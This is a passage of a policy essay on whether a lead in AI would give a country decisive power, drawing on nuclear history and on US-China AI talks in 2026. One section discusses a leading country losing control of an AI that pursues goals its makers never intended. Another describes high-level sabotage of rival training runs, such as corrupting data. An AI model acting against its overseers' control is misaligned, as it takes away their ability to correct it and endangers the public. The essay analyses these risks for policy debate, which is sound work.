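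Fearon compares a conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can keep bidding if it cares more. Better drones or a much larger economy would therefore not let a leader in AI conquer a nuclear power or make it give way on something vital.

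The leader would need either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence to escape this limit. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation.

Destroying a rival's entire arsenal would require near-perfect reliability against each warhead. If the rival has 100 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 37%. At 99.9% for each, it is about 90%. This calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. In practice, a single hidden fault in the attack could spare many warheads at once, and the attacker could estimate its odds only from simulations.

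A perfect defence looks even harder, because bombs do not have to arrive by missile. Fearon suggests that a threatened country could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities along with illegal drugs, or hide them on the seabed. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines into large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Russia's worries about American missile defence already seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances on its own. A country could guard its nuclear command systems against hacking by disconnecting them from outside networks and using codes printed on paper.

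Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome all this. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles in their bases, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Fearon objects that people can't usefully discuss policy if they may credit AI with any ability that physics allows. But he concedes that his argument would fail against an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders and officers.

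Neither can prove his case, but Fearon's seems stronger. The leader would have to succeed almost completely, because its rival would need only a few warheads to get through. Most of Fearon's countermeasures also use existing technology, so the rival could adopt them without matching the leader's AI. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point adds that AI would help hide weapons as well as find them, for instance by steering underwater drones that imitate missile submarines. It concludes that a decisive advantage might be short-lived and hard to recognise at the time.

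Fearon's argument is weakest on timing, because a country can take countermeasures only if it knows about the danger early enough. If the leading country's research was fast and secret, it might learn to find a rival's submarines before the rival suspected anything. It would then have to risk its own cities on an untested plan, and Fearon doubts that many leaders would take that risk.

His argument also applies only to countries with nuclear weapons, and most countries have none. He accepts that better AI could help a country take territory that no nuclear power regards as vital, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. He also accepts that if only one side could disable the other's military communications, that side might gain a great deal in the short run. He therefore makes a much stronger case against a strategic monopoly than against subnuclear dominance.

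### All or nothing, or a matter of degree

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, question whether being first in AI matters as much as being first with the bomb. They argue that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so what matters is whether it has one. They cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a sign of how much governments care whether another country gets the bomb. They see AI as more like the combustion engine, whose value rises gradually with its performance.

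On this view, a country with the second-best AI gets much of the benefit. If freely available models are good enough for most business and military uses, rivals have less need for the best chips. Horowitz and Kahn think export controls give the leading country only a limited time, and that it should decide how to use that time rather than expect to keep others out.

The American monopoly only partly fits their distinction. The first Soviet test alarmed Washington even though the Soviets had almost no usable bombs, which supports the idea of a sharp line. But the bomb's value in war depended on how many the United States had, because a few bombs may be enough to deter an attack but defeating a large country takes many.

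An advantage that grows gradually can also become very large if one country has many more chips than its rival. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. They and Aschenbrenner therefore disagree mainly about whether superintelligence will appear. METR has since measured faster progress at Anthropic, which makes superintelligence look less speculative than it did in June 2025, although METR did not study what a leader could do with it.

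In another chapter of the same collection, Vaynman and Volpe doubt there will be much of a lead to use. They expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. They also think a country briefly ahead would be too unsure of how large its lead was, or how long it would last, to try anything drastic. The forecasts of the 1940s suggest that officials may not feel so unsure. The CIA's belief that a Soviet bomb would come late encouraged the Americans to wait, but a government that underestimated its lead might rush instead.

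Horowitz and Kahn also worry that the nuclear comparison leads people to propose unworkable policies, such as an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, is more favourable to the comparison. Hatz finds that researchers use it in three ways that do not require AI to resemble the bomb closely. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from policies that failed, and point to the proposals of 1946 to show that governments can take radical ideas seriously. Differences between the technologies can also be instructive, for instance by explaining why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

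This is a good defence of using nuclear history as a source of ideas, but a weaker one of using it to predict how many months a lead will last or how likely its holder is to attack. Such predictions require the two cases to be alike, and Hatz notes that researchers have only one history to work from and cannot rerun it.

### A leader that cannot control its own system

The atomic bomb did not make decisions. The Modern War Institute essay points out that even the doomsday machine people feared in the Cold War was a simple device with no will. Whoever led in AI would depend on a system that might pursue goals its makers never intended, and the more powerful the system, the worse the consequences would be if it did.

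Hendrycks and colleagues think that a country that let AI carry out AI research at full speed without human involvement would probably lose control of it, because today's safeguards are only partly reliable and nobody can safely run repeated trials of the later stages. They contrast this risk with the fear of some Manhattan Project scientists, before the Trinity test, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior physicists, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the calculated risk was lower. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control because losing to a rival seemed even worse.

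Reducing this risk takes time, which uses up the lead. Aschenbrenner hopes the United States and its allies will be about two years ahead, so they could stop for perhaps six months to make their systems safer. If the lead were only as long as the current lag of freely downloadable models, a six-month pause would use up most or all of it. The leader would then have to choose between relying on an AI it did not trust and letting its rival catch up.

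A system that did follow orders would create another problem, because it would give great power to whoever controlled it. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), an essay on the website AI Frontiers, argues that a group whose AI could defeat every foreign army would also be stronger than its own country's army, courts and legislature. Truman's atomic bombs gave him no such power at home, because a president cannot govern citizens by threatening to bomb their cities.

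It might also be unclear who held the lead. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt whether the American government could control a powerful AI built by an American company. In 1945, by contrast, the government owned the bombs and the plants that made them.

### Attacks before the lead matures

Soviet spies stole the Manhattan Project's secrets, but as far as historians know they did not try to sabotage its plants. A rival might go further against an AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if any country tries to win a strategic monopoly through AI, its rivals will sabotage the effort. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

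"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of increasingly aggressive steps. A worried government would start by spying on its rival's AI companies. It could then secretly damage a training run, for example by corrupting the data or making chips fail more often. Companies might mistake this for an ordinary fault, because the results of training are hard to predict. If this failed, the government could openly attack the power and cooling systems of data centres, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten other targets.

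Hendrycks and colleagues do not think a leader could prevent all of this. Building data centres deep underground would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and would push the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers or disloyal employees could still get in. They therefore expect every major power to hold back, knowing that its rivals could disable its project.

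Their historical examples give this prediction limited support. They say that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, but in public he called for an ultimatum. They also mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but China still tested a bomb in 1964. The United States did attack Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but Iran was much weaker and had no nuclear weapons. This record suggests that governments are far more willing to attack the projects of weak rivals than those of great powers. Hacking is cheaper and easier to deny than bombing, though, so governments may be tempted to use it more often.

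Mueller argues that the danger depends more on what leaders believe than on what AI can do. Fearon may be right that AI will never make a disarming first strike possible, but a government that expected its rival to gain that ability could still attack out of fear. Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate the military potential of its AI. This advice is hard to follow because AI companies attract investors by making large claims.

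Mueller is less convinced than Hendrycks and colleagues that sabotage would follow automatically. China might be content to stay close behind, copy American advances and use them more effectively, in which case sabotage would destroy the work China was copying. The American AI industry is also large and spread over many sites, so crippling it by force would take a major attack, which could start a war between nuclear powers. Mueller worries more about small covert attacks, because the victim might not know whom to punish.

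A leader could try to prevent attacks by protecting its data centres, threatening retaliation or reassuring its rival, but Mueller points out that these methods can work against each other. Duplicating and guarding data centres slows the leader down. Leaving them exposed might reassure a rival that it could still stop the leader later, but would also make an attack easier.

Sabotage can deter a bid for dominance only if a rival can tell when a project has become dangerous and then do enough damage to stop it. Neither is certain. A cyberattack that delayed a training run by two weeks would matter if the leader was a month ahead, but not if it was two years ahead. The threat of sabotage would therefore be most effective against leads that were already short.

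### When racing makes sense

These arguments bear directly on whether a country should race to be first. Suppose that racing raises its chance of coming first by d, and that coming first rather than second is worth V. Racing also adds a probability r of losing control of the AI, at a cost of L, and a probability a of suffering an attack, at a cost of A. Racing is worthwhile if

dV > rL + aA

If the lead would soon fade, or if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, V is fairly small. L stays the same, because an AI that has escaped control does the same harm however short its maker's lead was. The case for racing is then weak. Fearon sees no reason for panic or for extreme and costly measures.

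If Aschenbrenner is right, V is enormous. But an AI able to defeat every army would also do enormous harm if its makers lost control of it, and rivals would have far more reason to attack. If L and A grow in proportion to V, V cancels out of the inequality and the decision depends on the probabilities.

As an invented example, suppose that coming first is worth V to a country, losing control is a loss of 2V, and an attack is a loss of 0.5V. Racing raises the chance of coming first by 20 percentage points, an expected gain of 0.2V, but adds a 10% risk of attack. If it also adds a 5% risk of losing control, the total expected loss is 0.15V and racing is worthwhile. If it adds a 10% risk of losing control, the expected loss rises to 0.25V and the country does better to hold back.

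The AI Frontiers essay makes a similar argument in words. It calls the race a trap because the assumption that makes victory attractive also makes the race dangerous. It concludes that the United States and China would both prefer joint restraint and would race only if each expected the other to. They would therefore need only enough verification for each to be fairly confident that the other was holding back. It argues that spies could recognise a superintelligence project by its vast data centres and electricity use. This is less convincing now that companies build such data centres for ordinary business.

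Aschenbrenner expects any such agreement to collapse. If a few months could decide everything, a country that secretly broke the agreement would win, so each side would fear that the other was about to break it. He would rather the United States gain a clear lead first, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting limits on dangerous AI. Like the Baruch Plan, this offer asks the weaker side to accept limits while it is behind. Stalin preferred to catch up, and China might also refuse if its government thought it could do the same.

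A short lead makes winning less valuable, but it also gives the winner a reason to act quickly. American officials who expected the atomic monopoly to last for years could put off hard decisions. A government that expected its AI lead to disappear within months would have to use it soon if at all, perhaps before it had tested its systems properly. A rival that knew this would have more reason to strike first.

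Experts disagree about whether a faster race would increase or reduce the danger. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which neither side knows what the other's AI can do, and argues that a quick, open race could be safer. Her argument depends on openness, but a country close to a decisive advantage would have little reason to reveal it. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks speed is the danger because it pushes companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Hatz also describes a mathematical model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In that model, spending more on safety can increase the overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

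The American decision not to attack in the 1940s is weak evidence about how a leader in AI would behave. Another government or a company might choose differently, and so might the United States if it had a weapon that killed few people. Stalin did not rely on American restraint, and a country that fell behind in AI might well be just as unwilling to trust the leader.

### Talks between the United States and China

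The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss some of these dangers. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they had just held talks on AI in September 2026, while President Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The dialogue's name is misleading, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind.

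The US and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes statements from both governments. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on communications for military crises.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports him saying that competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement. He said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American AI companies to keep their lead.

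None of these steps requires either country to slow down or give up an advantage, which makes them much easier to accept than the Baruch Plan. For the same reason, they do little to reduce the incentive to race. The incident channel could help if one side mistook an accident in a data centre for an attack, but a government that had secretly sabotaged its rival would have no reason to admit it. The rule on human involvement would still allow a person to order a devastating cyberattack.

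The United States is still trying to preserve its lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said China was probably "many years behind" in making its own. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
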